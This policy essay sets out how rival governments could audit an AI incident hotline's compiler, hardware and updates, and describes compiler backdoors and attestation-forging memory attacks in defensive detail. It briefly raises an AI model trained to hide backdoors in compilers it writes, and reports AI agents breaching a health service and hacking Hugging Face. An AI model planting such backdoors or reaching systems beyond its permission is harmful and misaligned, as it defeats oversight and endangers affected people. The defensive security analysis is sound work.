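A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because the testers may have the wrong version of the source or T may have a bug. Engineers then have to find the differing bytes and trace them to a cause, as they would after a failed comparison of two builds.

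### An independent compiler for each government

Each government could avoid the problem by compiling the terminal's program with a compiler it trusts. But then the American and Chinese binaries would differ, and inspectors could no longer verify an installed program by comparing hashes. Double-compiling lets both governments use one agreed compiler to compile the program, while each checks that compiler with one of its own.

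The governments first freeze the agreed compiler and its source and record the hashes. Each then chooses one or more independent compilers, preferably in secret, and runs the test on its own machines. Because they choose after the freeze, someone who has already planted a backdoor can't adapt it to the chosen compilers. Each government relies only on its own result, so they don't need to exchange commitments, and a false claim of a match by one wouldn't mislead the other.

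If Beijing finds a mismatch, it can hand over the binary from the second compilation. That binary should depend only on the agreed source, so it reveals little about Beijing's secret compiler. American engineers can examine the bytes that differ and check which version matches the source. Requiring this evidence also prevents either side from delaying approval by simply claiming that the test failed. If the test succeeds in Washington but fails in Beijing, the two sides should find out why before using the compiler, since the American test may have used a compiler with the same backdoor.

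Checking with several independent compilers is better than checking with one. If each of three compilers had an independent 1% chance of containing the matching backdoor, all three would have it in one case in a million. In 2018 Yrjan Skrimstad of the University of Oslo planted Thompson's attack in a compiler for the language Go and detected it with three compilers.

In practice, the compilers may have common ancestors. In the first publicly known use of the test outside Wheeler's own work, developers checked the compiler of GNU Mes, a small program for building other tools. They used three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and the results were identical bit for bit. Wheeler welcomed the result but said it increased confidence only to a limited extent because the systems were so similar. A backdoor in an early GCC could have passed to all three versions. The developers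 later added a test with a different compiler, TCC.

### Compilers written by AI

A government used to have few compilers to choose from, because writing one took years. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which 16 AI agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks. The compiler cost just under $20,000 and has about 100,000 lines of Rust code. It can compile Linux for three types of processor, but the programs it produces run slowly.

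The compiler also made many mistakes. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, cites a test in which it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one random generator and 5 of 101 from another. He then had an AI from OpenAI fix the bugs he found. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new tests with each generator turned up no further errors. Regehr is still sure the compiler has other bugs that these generators can't expose.

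Such errors matter less when T is used only for double-compiling. If a bug in T affects the test at all, it will almost certainly produce a mismatch, which wastes time. A bug could produce a false match only by making the exact change that preserves the backdoor, which is extremely unlikely to happen by accident. It also doesn't matter if T produces slow code, because the engineers need B only once.

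It is harder to tell whether an AI-written compiler is independent. Regehr notes that AI models have many C compilers in their training data. Any copying of GCC's design, or even of some of its bugs, shouldn't matter much, because a backdoor of Thompson's type is in a compiler's binary and not in the source code that models are trained on.

The project's reliance on GCC is a bigger concern. The agents had no internet access, but they used GCC as a reference to find their own errors. Their assembler and linker were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's in a demonstration. If a government did the same while checking GCC, a corrupt assembler could affect both sides of the comparison. The government would need to get an assembler and linker from elsewhere or have an AI finish writing them.

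The new compiler also needs a Rust compiler to turn it into a binary. A backdoor in the Rust compiler would have to recognise a program that didn't exist when someone planted it, which is difficult. An AI company could more plausibly train its model to hide a particular backdoor in any C compiler the model writes. Beijing should therefore not use an American model to write its compiler, and Washington should not use a Chinese one. Each could also commission compilers from two domestic AI companies.

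With these precautions, an AI-written compiler seems independent enough, and it is cheap enough for each government to order several after freezing the agreed compiler. However, it can only check a compiler written in a language it can compile. Recent versions of GCC are written mostly in C++, so a C compiler can't check them directly. The terminal's designers could choose a small compiler written in C instead of GCC.

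### Building every tool from 357 bytes

Engineers can build a new compiler without using any large binary, instead of testing an existing one. The developers of GNU Guix, a free operating system, adopted this approach in 2023. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes their chain of tools, which starts from a 357-byte program called hex0.

Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring comments. For example, it turns the text "58" into the byte 58, which is an Intel-compatible processor's instruction to take a value from its stack. The source of hex0 is a list of such pairs with an explanation beside them, and hex0 can compile this source into an exact copy of itself. The program is 714 digits long, so an engineer with the processor's manual could check every instruction by hand in a few days.

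Each later tool adds a little convenience, such as names for memory addresses. GNU's announcement of the patch lists about ten small programs, from a project called stage0, that lead up to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C. M2-Planet builds Mes, the small program checked earlier with Wheeler's test, and GNU Guix then builds the rest of the system through a more traditional series of C compilers.

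Some binaries remain outside the chain. Guix still needs a ready-made copy of Guile, a language interpreter, to direct the build, and the whole build runs on an existing Linux kernel and processor. Zakaria (2026) built tools for C++ from the same 357 bytes and added an automatic report of every outside program the build uses. The report lists only hex0 and the command shell bash, but even a short list can leave a large amount of unread code. The bash in the NixOS installer that Malka's team examined is more than 3,700 times the size of hex0, and it was one of the programs their doctored strip infected. Another project, builder-hex0, provides a tiny kernel in the same style, which could replace Linux for the early steps.

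Huberdeau (2026), in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, starts from the shell instead. His C compiler, pnut, can build itself and TCC from readable source with any standard shell. Several shells by different authors exist, so a government can combine this approach with double-compiling by running the build in each shell and comparing the results. It could also write its own shell. NLnet, the foundation supporting the project, says on its *Pnut* page that this takes fewer steps than starting from hex0 and doesn't need a different starting binary for each type of processor. The project's goal is to build GCC this way.

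With either method, people must still trust or read the source of every tool in the chain. Reading is manageable for the small programs at the start but not for GCC, which has millions of lines. An incident terminal sends short texts and doesn't need a compiler that produces the fastest code, so its designers could end the chain at a small C compiler, which two teams could realistically read in full.

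### Proving what the compiler did

Governments can also reduce how much they need to trust the compiler by proving that its output is correct. CompCert, a C compiler by the French researcher Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a computer-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program requires. Leroy estimated that the original work took about three person-years. In 2011, Regehr's group reported that random tests had found errors in CompCert's unverified parts but none in the verified ones.

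The proof covers the translation method but not the binary that carries it out. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (Silva and Pereira, 2025) points out that all of CompCert's guarantees fail if someone has corrupted that binary. CompCert is built with the compiler for another language, OCaml, and Thompson's attack would work as well there as in C. The Camlboot project has reduced this risk by building the OCaml compiler up from simple, readable tools and checking the result with a different compiler.

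CakeML's developers ran their compiler, which is for a language related to OCaml, on its own source inside a proof tool. This produced a binary and a proof that the binary behaves as the source specifies. The translation used no ordinary compiler that could have inserted a backdoor. However, the proof tool itself runs as a binary, and programmers have to write the terminal in CakeML's language.

For C programs, engineers can check each binary against its source code instead of verifying the compiler. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein did this for seL4, an operating-system kernel whose source code had been formally verified, using an ordinary version of GCC with moderate optimisation. Their tools translated each function's source and machine code into mathematical formulas, and automatic solvers then searched for an input on which the two behaved differently.

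If the source accepted a position *n* only when *n* < 512, but the compiler changed this to *n* ≤ 512, the solver would report *n* = 512 as an input on which the source and binary differ. If no such input exists, the binary is correct for that function, even if the compiler is corrupt. The check covered all the C functions in the earlier proof but not the hand-written assembly. It depends on the solvers being correct and on an accurate model of the processor, though two governments could each use their own solvers.

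Silva and Pereira propose a simpler check for cryptographic code. Their method calculates one number from the source and another from the compiled program, and the two have to match. For instance, if the symbols *a*, + and *b* have the codes 4, 3 and 7, the expression *a* + *b* becomes 2^4 × 3^3 × 5^7, or 33,750,000. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so the number preserves both the symbols and their order. An extra instruction would add another prime and change the result, which would expose a function the governments had not agreed to.

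The rules are short enough for each government to write its own checker. But the prototype, Charon, isn't ready for a real terminal. It accepts only a limited form of C without pointer arithmetic, and it produces code for a simplified processor with unlimited registers (the slots that hold the values a processor is working on).

AI has made verified compilers much less work to build. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes one that an AI agent wrote and proved correct in 34 days under one person's supervision. The compiler has about 38,000 lines of Lean, of which 31,000 are theorems and proofs. The researcher did not read the verified code. The proofs still depend on definitions of the source language (about 200 lines) and the processor (about 500 lines). Another 1,200 lines, which read programs and print assembly code, are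 unverified. The source language has no user-defined procedures, so it is far simpler than C.

A proof could easily have missed one of Axon's bugs. The compiler stored values in a register that Apple's operating system reserves for itself, but the definition of the processor didn't include this rule. Rinard found the bug by running a test program.

### Effort and remaining trust

For a small program, the approaches compare roughly as follows. The estimates of effort assume an experienced team and existing tools.

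| Approach | Effort | What the governments still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Double-compiling | Weeks, if the compiler builds reproducibly | The compiler's source, and the absence of a matching backdoor in the independent tools |
| Building from a small seed | Weeks to run the chain, and months to read it up to a small C compiler | Every source file in the chain, and the kernel and shell or driver that run it |
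| Verified compiler | Little for an existing one, months or more for a new one | The definitions of the language and processor, the proof checker, and usually the compiler's own binary, assembler and linker |
| Checking the finished binary | Months for a small program, less for later versions | The same definitions, the translation tools and the solvers |

None of them protects against a corrupt processor.

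Double-compiling is the best place to start, because it takes the least work and each government can do it privately. A compiler built up from a small seed, such as hex0 or a home-made shell, can serve as the independent compiler. The designers can make both methods easier by choosing a small C compiler for the terminal at the outset.

For the kernel and the small program that holds the keys, the governments should also check the finished binary against the source. This would catch a backdoor that the other tests missed, and the code is small enough to make the check practical. They should check the exact file that the terminals will run, after `strip` and every other tool has processed it.

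## Checking the installed machines and approving updates

The checks on the source, the build and the compiler give both governments a binary they accept. That binary protects the channel only if the terminals run it, on processors that follow its instructions and do nothing else. A technician could install a different program an hour after the inspectors leave.

A government can inspect the terminal in its own capital whenever it likes. It needs the other government's cooperation only to check a machine that government holds, or to get equipment from it that is safe to install at home.

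### Reading memory and measuring the start-up

The most direct check is to switch the terminal off, connect a reader to its memory chip, copy everything and compare the hash with the agreed one. The inspectors should bring their own reader. If they ask the terminal for its hash instead, an altered program can return the agreed one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare firmware that falsifies its hash to Thompson's compiler. They suggest using a microscope to scan the memory that holds the first start-up code.

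Many small processors store the program internally, so inspectors have to read it through a connection on the chip. If the program takes up 200 kilobytes of a one-megabyte memory, an altered version could keep a clean copy in the remaining space and show inspectors that copy instead. The governments can prevent this by filling the space with agreed random data, which can't be compressed and so leaves no room for a second copy. They also have to read the memory in the screen, keyboard and network parts, or choose parts without rewritable memory. The host erases its secret keys before the inspection and loads new ones afterwards.

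Reading a machine's memory shows what it held at that moment, while measured start-up records what the machine loads every time it starts. A small program in permanent memory hashes the next program before running it, and that program does the same for the one after. Each hash is sent to a separate security chip, which keeps a running value and replaces it with a hash of the old value and the new measurement. Programs that start later can add to this value but can't restore an earlier one, so altered firmware leaves the wrong result even if it then loads an untouched operating system. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the value, so nobody can reuse an old response. The record is reliable only if the first program measures correctly, and it doesn't cover a break-in after start-up.

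An inspector can remotely check the signed hash that a trusted execution environment reports. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, points out that such a report proves what code the processor loaded, not that the code is correct.

The report may come from the wrong machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying a report to the connection that carries it. With all seven, a user could verify a genuine server and then send data to a malicious one.

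### Forging a signed report for $159

Since 2025, researchers have shown that anyone with physical possession of a server can defeat these protections cheaply. The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced one such attack, called Battering RAM, in September 2025. Its board cost less than 50 euros, gave access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, and left no trace. The attack worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

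An attack on the newer DDR5 followed within weeks. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that cost under $1,000, where earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. The attack exploits the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same text. When an Intel server signs a report, it fills a table with numbers and then looks up entries according to successive pieces of a secret number. The attackers record how each entry looks when encrypted. Without decrypting anything, they can then recognise which entry the server reads back, and this gives them a piece of the secret. With pieces of 4 bits, for example, they would have 16 entries to tell apart and would need 64 lookups to recover a 256-bit number. From the secret number they can calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues took such a key from a fully updated machine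 and used it to sign reports for programs that had no protection.

DDRop, an attack that researchers disclosed in September 2026, uses a board that makes the memory discard a write without the processor detecting it. The processor later reads the old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this because the old data still decrypts properly. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used the attack on Intel's TDX system to start a backdoored program and replace its recorded hash with that of a legitimate one. The processor then signed the false hash with its genuine key. The parts cost $159, and an attacker needs one brief visit to install them. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the attacker must also control the server's ordinary software, which the owner of a machine always does.

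Some attacks don't need a board. AMD's processors are supposed to prevent old firmware from signing as new firmware. Each chip has a secret seed, and the start-up code hashes it repeatedly before passing it on, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. Firmware with version number 3 receives the seed after 252 hashes, and version 5 after 250. Version 5 can hash its value twice more to get version 3's, but version 3 can't reverse the hashes to get version 5's. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the original seed from a first-generation chip using software alone, which let them forge reports for any version. The flaw they used is in permanent memory, so AMD can't remove it from chips already sold. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another software attack that can forge AMD's reports, by redirecting the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker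 controls.

The manufacturers mostly leave protection against physical attacks to others. AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that the system was never meant to resist such attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not correct the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic and proposes that the organisation guarding a machine sign a certificate for its processor, so that a customer such as a bank can tell that its data is in a guarded data centre.

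That certificate would be worthless between rival governments. If Beijing vouches for a machine in Beijing, Washington learns only that the machine is held by the government most likely to attack it. A state can spend weeks on an attack that researchers complete in a day, practice on identical machines, and compel the manufacturer's local staff to help. A signed report is still useful to a government checking its own terminal, since a burglar or a careless technician may not have had time to forge one. It should count for very little as evidence about a machine that the other government holds.

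### Dismantling five devices out of ten

A government that installs equipment from its rival can take some of it apart. Inspectors usually ruin a device when they examine it thoroughly, so they need several and must choose at random which ones to examine.

Suppose Washington supplies ten supposedly identical devices and Beijing dismantles five at random. If Washington has altered one of them, Beijing has a 50% chance of picking it. If Washington has altered three, Beijing misses them only if all three are among the five it leaves alone. The chance of this is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or one in 12, so Beijing finds at least one about 92% of the time.

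Washington gains nothing from an altered device that stays in a cupboard. If Beijing then picks one of the remaining five at random and puts it into service, the chances are:

| Altered devices out of ten | Beijing finds at least one | Beijing finds none and installs an altered one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Altering more devices therefore makes success less likely, so a cheat does best by altering only one. That device has a 10% chance of being installed, because Beijing is equally likely to install any of the ten. Ordering 100 devices would reduce the chance to 1%. Dismantling more devices would not reduce it, but would make discovery more likely, which may be what deters a government that would be embarrassed to be caught.

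These figures assume that the inspectors recognise every alteration they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 25% with one altered device, and from 92% to about 59% with three. Dismantling all ten devices would not help if they share a flaw that the inspectors have no method to detect.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests examining about one in 1,000 devices at the factory. If a violator slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one. With ten altered devices, the chance is only 1%. This rate suits a treaty on AI chips, where a violator may need thousands of altered devices, but not cryptographic equipment, where a spy needs only one altered terminal.

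If Beijing alone relies on the devices, it can select which to inspect by rolling dice in private. If both governments rely on them, neither should control the choice. They can number the devices from 0 to 9, have each side commit to a digit with a hash, as with the keys, and add the two digits without carrying. If Washington chose 7 and Beijing 5, the inspectors take device 2. They repeat this until they have enough devices, ignoring duplicates. Both sides should seal all ten devices before the selection, because random choice doesn't protect against a later swap.

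### What people can see in a processor

Taking a device apart is useful only if the inspectors can understand what they find. A modern processor has billions of transistors, each far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. The 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran many early home computers, has only a few thousand. Hobbyists photographed one through a microscope, traced its circuits and in 2010 published a working simulation of the whole chip. Two governments could do the same, then compare every chip they open with a shared set of photographs.

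An old processor also offers an assurance that no inspection can, because a chip made in 1990 can't contain a backdoor designed for an alert program written in 2027. A counterfeiter could still put a new chip in an old case, however. An old processor would take perhaps several seconds to authenticate a 512-byte alert, which is tolerable. But it can't keep programs apart in memory, so a kernel like seL4 won't run on it. The designers would have to use separate processors for the keys and the screen, joined by a simple connection. Reliable old stock will also run out eventually.

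With open hardware, the designers publish the circuits of a modern chip. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open projects for security chips, as possible starting points. Each government can study the design or prove properties of it at home, much as it would with source code. It must still check that the factory made that design. Inspectors can grind a chip down one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the published layout. Since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so that several teams can work at once. Inspectors must also check that the layout matches the published circuits. The process destroys the chips, so it can cover only a sample.

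A programmable chip, or FPGA, leaves the factory as a grid of general-purpose logic, and the buyer loads a circuit into it. The manufacturer can't easily plant a backdoor in advance, because it doesn't know which part of the grid will hold the secret key, and the buyer can put the key somewhere different in every terminal. The governments can review the circuit's description as they would a program, and check the file they load by comparing its hash. They can't easily inspect the grid itself or the part of the chip that loads the file. The software that turns the description into that file is a kind of compiler, so it needs the same tests as the compiler for the terminal's program. Both countries make programmable chips, so each can load the same circuit into a chip from its own supplier.

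Even a simple chip can be broken into. The RP2350, a small processor from the British company Raspberry Pi, has a setting that permanently disables the debugging connection engineers can use to read its memory. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how the researchers restored the connection with laser pulses and read out a secret. They needed about $250,000 of laboratory equipment, which an intelligence service could easily afford, and had to open the chip's package from behind. A guard would probably notice if a terminal were taken to a laboratory, and inspectors can look for the damage. The governments should still change the keys whenever a terminal has been out of sight.

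### Proposals for hardware that both sides trust

Researchers on AI agreements have studied a harder version of this problem, in which governments would verify how their rivals use thousands of AI chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips would be robust enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected environments and related security hardware. Companies also have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had similar doubts about whether the chips could resist a well-resourced state, and expected that computers both sides trust would take years to develop.

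Baker and colleagues therefore recommend separate monitoring devices. Both sides would use the same design, which should be as simple as possible, open to inspection and perhaps jointly developed. Both would scan the devices, tear down a random sample and oversee the factory. These checks would be difficult with thousands of AI chips in use, but an incident channel may need fewer than a dozen devices, and the devices can be slow.

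Aarne and Petrie also consider pairing two processors, one from each bloc. Both perform the same calculation, and the device locks itself if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor then does nothing unless the other has a matching one. The pair works well for authentication tags, which have only one correct value, but not for signatures that use a fresh random number. Both sides must also trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

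A pair that locks would let one side silence an alert channel, as would the reverse firewall that shuts down after an invalid signature. The terminal should instead display the alert with a warning so that the operators can confirm it by telephone. A pair is worth using only if the governments must share a machine. If each builds its own terminal with parts from suppliers it trusts, as the CATALINK designers proposed, neither has to dismantle the other's processors.

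*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now. The most demanding level of assurance it discusses, which includes destructive tests of hardware samples and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

### A frozen version and an urgent fix

Each approval applies to one exact version of the software. If someone later finds a serious flaw, the governments can either keep the version they checked, knowing it has the flaw, or install a fix that nobody has checked.

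American agencies already face delays in getting approved updates. They generally have to use cryptographic software certified under FIPS 140, a government standard whose current version is FIPS 140-3. A laboratory tests the software, then NIST and its Canadian partner review the results and certify particular versions. Waits of more than a year have been common. OpenSSL released version 3.1.2 in August 2023, but its cryptographic module wasn't certified under FIPS 140-3 until March 2025. Correcting certified code produces an uncertified version, although the programme has a shorter review for fixes to published vulnerabilities.

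A terminal has much less code than OpenSSL, but its reviewers would also have to look for malicious code. If a joint approval took 19 months, the terminals would run for much of their service life with flaws that both governments knew about.

Skipping the review would also be a mistake, because an update can remove a protection. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* that a firmware update quietly removed memory encryption from some of AMD's desktop processors, and that the company promised to restore it after users complained. The terminal's designers should prefer a processor that needs no firmware updates.

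### Reviewing only what changed

Separate implementations avoid most of the conflict. Each government can correct its own program without permission, as long as the new version still processes the agreed sample messages correctly. Only changes to the specification or shared code need both governments' approval, and these follow the procedure below.

The side that proposes a change supplies the new source code, the reason for the change and, if it fixes a flaw, an input that makes the old version fail. Both sides compare the new frozen package with the old one to list every changed line, then review those lines and everything that depends on them. Suppose a change raises the maximum length of an alert from 512 bytes to 1,024. If a routine in another file still reserves only 512 bytes, a longer alert would overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and reviewers could not see this from the changed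 line alone. They therefore need a list of every routine that uses the changed value, which ordinary programming tools can produce.

Next, both sides repeat the tests and proofs, build the program separately and compare hashes as they did for the first version. They should also compare the new binary with the old one, routine by routine. If a routine's instructions have changed but its source and everything it uses have not, the engineers must find out why.

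Each government then signs a short record containing the new version's number and hash, and the hash of the version it replaces. Nobody may install the update without both signatures. The safest terminal cannot accept updates over the network, so an intruder on the network has no update mechanism to attack. Instead, technicians bring a new memory chip, check the signatures and the chip's contents on a separate computer, and fit the chip by hand, which takes an afternoon.

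If each capital has two terminals, the technicians can update one and leave the other unchanged for a week. With a test message every hour, as on the Washington–Moscow hotline, the new version will handle 168 test messages before they update the second terminal. The technicians keep the old chip under seal so that they can put it back within minutes. The governments also need a simpler backup link, such as a telephone line with its own equipment, that shares no code with the terminals. They should never update the main and backup links in the same week.

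Keeping the old version is risky because someone could reinstall it to bring back the flaw. Computers often guard against this with a counter that only goes up, and they refuse any version or data with a lower number. *Hello Again* (2026) shows how weak that protection can be against someone with access to the machine. It describes a small board built to get around such counters, and a mistake in AMD's use of them that allows the attack even if the memory chip with the counter is sound. The governments should therefore change the channel's secret keys after the trial week and load the new ones only into the new version. A terminal that an intruder has returned to the old version then can't produce a valid tag.

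### Vetoes and false emergencies

Since an update needs two signatures, either government can block it. It might do so because it is already exploiting the flaw the update would fix, or because it wants a concession in another negotiation.

Aarne and Petrie examine such vetoes in a scheme for AI chips. All the major states would have to sign each update, and an update would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep using old rules. But the chips lock when an update expires, so a state that had found a way around the locks on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to let some of the signatories, such as a majority, extend the current version. With two governments, a majority means both, which leaves the veto in place. If one signature is enough, a government can publicly agree to new rules while secretly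 keeping some of its chips on the old ones.

If an incident channel's software never expires, a government cannot shut the channel down by refusing to sign an update, because the old version keeps running. This also removes the pressure on governments to install updates, but a government that keeps a flawed version mostly endangers its own terminal.

The governments also need a way to handle a flaw when one of them will not sign the correction. They can prepare a reduced version of the program, audit it fully and sign it before the channel opens. It might accept only a dozen numbered messages, such as "we have lost control of an AI system" or "call us now", and ignore free text. Either government could switch its terminal to this version at any time without asking the other. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar fallback for AI chips but expect it to be very hard to build at first, because the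 restricted chips would still have to do useful work. The terminal version should be easier to build because it only requires leaving out code. If the flaw is in code that the full and reduced versions share, the governments have to use the backup link.

The agreement can also set a deadline for responding to a proposed correction. If one side has supplied an input that makes the program fail, the other must sign the correction or propose a different one within, say, ten days. A government can ignore the deadline, but it then has to explain why it wants to keep a fault that both sides can reproduce.

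A government could use a false emergency to get a backdoor installed. It reports a serious flaw, supplies a correction that contains the backdoor and insists that there is no time for a review. The flaw may even be real, if the government's own programmers planted it months earlier for this purpose. Something like this happened with the xz backdoor. A few days before Andres Freund exposed it, someone using the name Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt the newest version of xz, which contained the backdoor.

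The reduced version is a good defence against this as well. In any emergency, both governments can switch to it within minutes and then review the correction at the usual pace, so nobody has to rush to sign new code. Emergency rules should let either side turn functions off but never add any. If the governments want a fast route for small corrections, they can limit each correction to a few lines of code, require an input that demonstrates the flaw, and remove the correction if it hasn't passed a full review within 30 days.

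A third country or a criminal might also forge a warning about the channel, hoping that both governments will take their terminals out of service during a real incident. Officials should therefore confirm any warning over the backup link before acting on it, speaking with people whose voices they know from the regular tests. Because voices can be faked, the callers should also exchange single-use code words from a sealed list. Each government should keep its update-signing key on a computer that never connects to a network, and require two officials to be present when anyone uses the key.

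## How much audit an AI incident channel would need

An incident channel could be a plain text link or a system that compares the two governments' secrets, and the second could need hundreds of times as much code. The governments should decide what the channel has to do, and how quickly, before they estimate the cost of auditing it.

### What the channel has to carry

The most detailed public proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh suggest a voluntary channel, run by civilian agencies, for urgent technical facts. The State Department could lead on the American side, supported by CAISI, the government's main point of contact with AI companies. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The channel would not carry accusations,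 intelligence or arguments about AI policy.

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. That would exclude many embarrassing events. For example, EconoTimes reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, so the event probably wouldn't justify contacting Beijing urgently.

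Such cases can go into a slower exchange. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal notification of an incident. Only notification needs a fast link. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that would agree on definitions, share routine information and review incidents afterwards. Officials can do all of this in meetings and ordinary letters, so the terminal needs no code for these tasks.

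The terminal then has to handle about five kinds of message: an alert, an update, a question, a receipt and a notice that the incident is over. Each could combine a numbered phrase, which both sides have translated in advance, with up to 512 bytes of free text. The Washington–Moscow hotline carried messages in both Russian and English to guard against translation errors, according to a 1963 press caption that Crypto Museum reproduces.

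In the CATALINK design, a device confirms a message only after decrypting it, so the confirmation shows that the machine worked but not that anyone read the message. A duty officer should therefore be able to send a separate receipt that commits the government to nothing. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) supports this idea because a Chinese official may be allowed to acknowledge a message long before anyone has approved a reply.

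### How quickly an alert has to arrive

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recounts how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the incident, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Neither account gives its length in hours, but the incident is a good test of the existing lines.

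Suppose a similar swarm had got into a Chinese platform at 6 p.m. on a Friday in Washington. A call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh, so even if the Pentagon had asked at once, the call could not have taken place before 6 p.m. on Sunday. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminals who broke into a network in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move from the first computer to another, which is one-sixtieth of the notice period.

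Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines a more urgent case. An AI system in a third country starts accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together. No incident on that scale has happened, and a channel between two capitals might be too slow to help if one did.

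A reasonable target would be a human receipt within 15 minutes and a conversation between technical experts within an hour. CATALINK's best case of ten minutes would meet the first target, and always-on terminals would be faster. Sending 512 bytes takes well under a second on almost any line, so designers can choose slow, simple hardware that is easier to inspect.

Governments will have no time for an audit once an incident begins. The terminal checks an alert's authentication tags in a fraction of a second. If operators suspect the program itself, a technician can copy the contents of a spare terminal's memory chip and compare their hash with the agreed one. The comparison takes seconds, although opening the terminal and copying the chip take longer.

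### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a defence link since 2008. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days, according to Freeman and McFarland. In 2001, when an American intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador. Elmgren and Koh instead describe an unanswered call on the leaders' hotline. In 2022 American defence chiefs could not reach their counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and in 2023 Beijing refused a call on the defence link after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

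The defence link did work in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that the United States would not manufacture a crisis before its election.

Freeman and McFarland think Chinese leaders see hotlines as encouraging American risk-taking, the way seat belts might encourage speeding. They also say that junior Chinese officials who talk directly to a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence, so nobody wants to respond until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days.

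Communication might go better in an AI incident, because the incident need not start with an American ship or aircraft near China. It would be more like 2020, when Beijing badly wanted information. But if an AI system failed during a crisis over Taiwan, the same silence could follow. *Call Me Maybe*, a short investigation of hotlines, found little empirical evidence of how well they work.

In all these failures, the delay came from people's decisions and not from faulty equipment, so even a perfect audit would not have prevented it. Before paying for a more elaborate terminal, the two governments should pay for duty officers who have permission to acknowledge an alert.

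Those officers will cost more than the software. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five people working 1,700 hours each. With a linguist and a technical officer always on duty in each capital, the channel would need about 20 people. An existing office could take on some of this work. The Pentagon office that manages the American end of the defence link has 26 service members and four civilians, according to Electrospaces, and also handles the defence secretary's other communications.

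### An illustrative reading budget

The team sizes and reading speed in this illustrative budget are assumptions. Two governments each provide four readers, and every reader goes through the whole program three times: once for ordinary bugs, once to compare the code with the specification, and once to look for functions that the specification doesn't mention. At 150 lines an hour, one reading of 3,000 lines takes 20 hours. Eight readers making three passes each complete 24 readings, which take 480 hours in total.

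A text terminal might have about 3,000 lines of its own code. A larger shared program, with attachments, user accounts and a searchable archive, might have 30,000. Software for secure computation on confidential data, together with a stripped-down operating system, might have a million.

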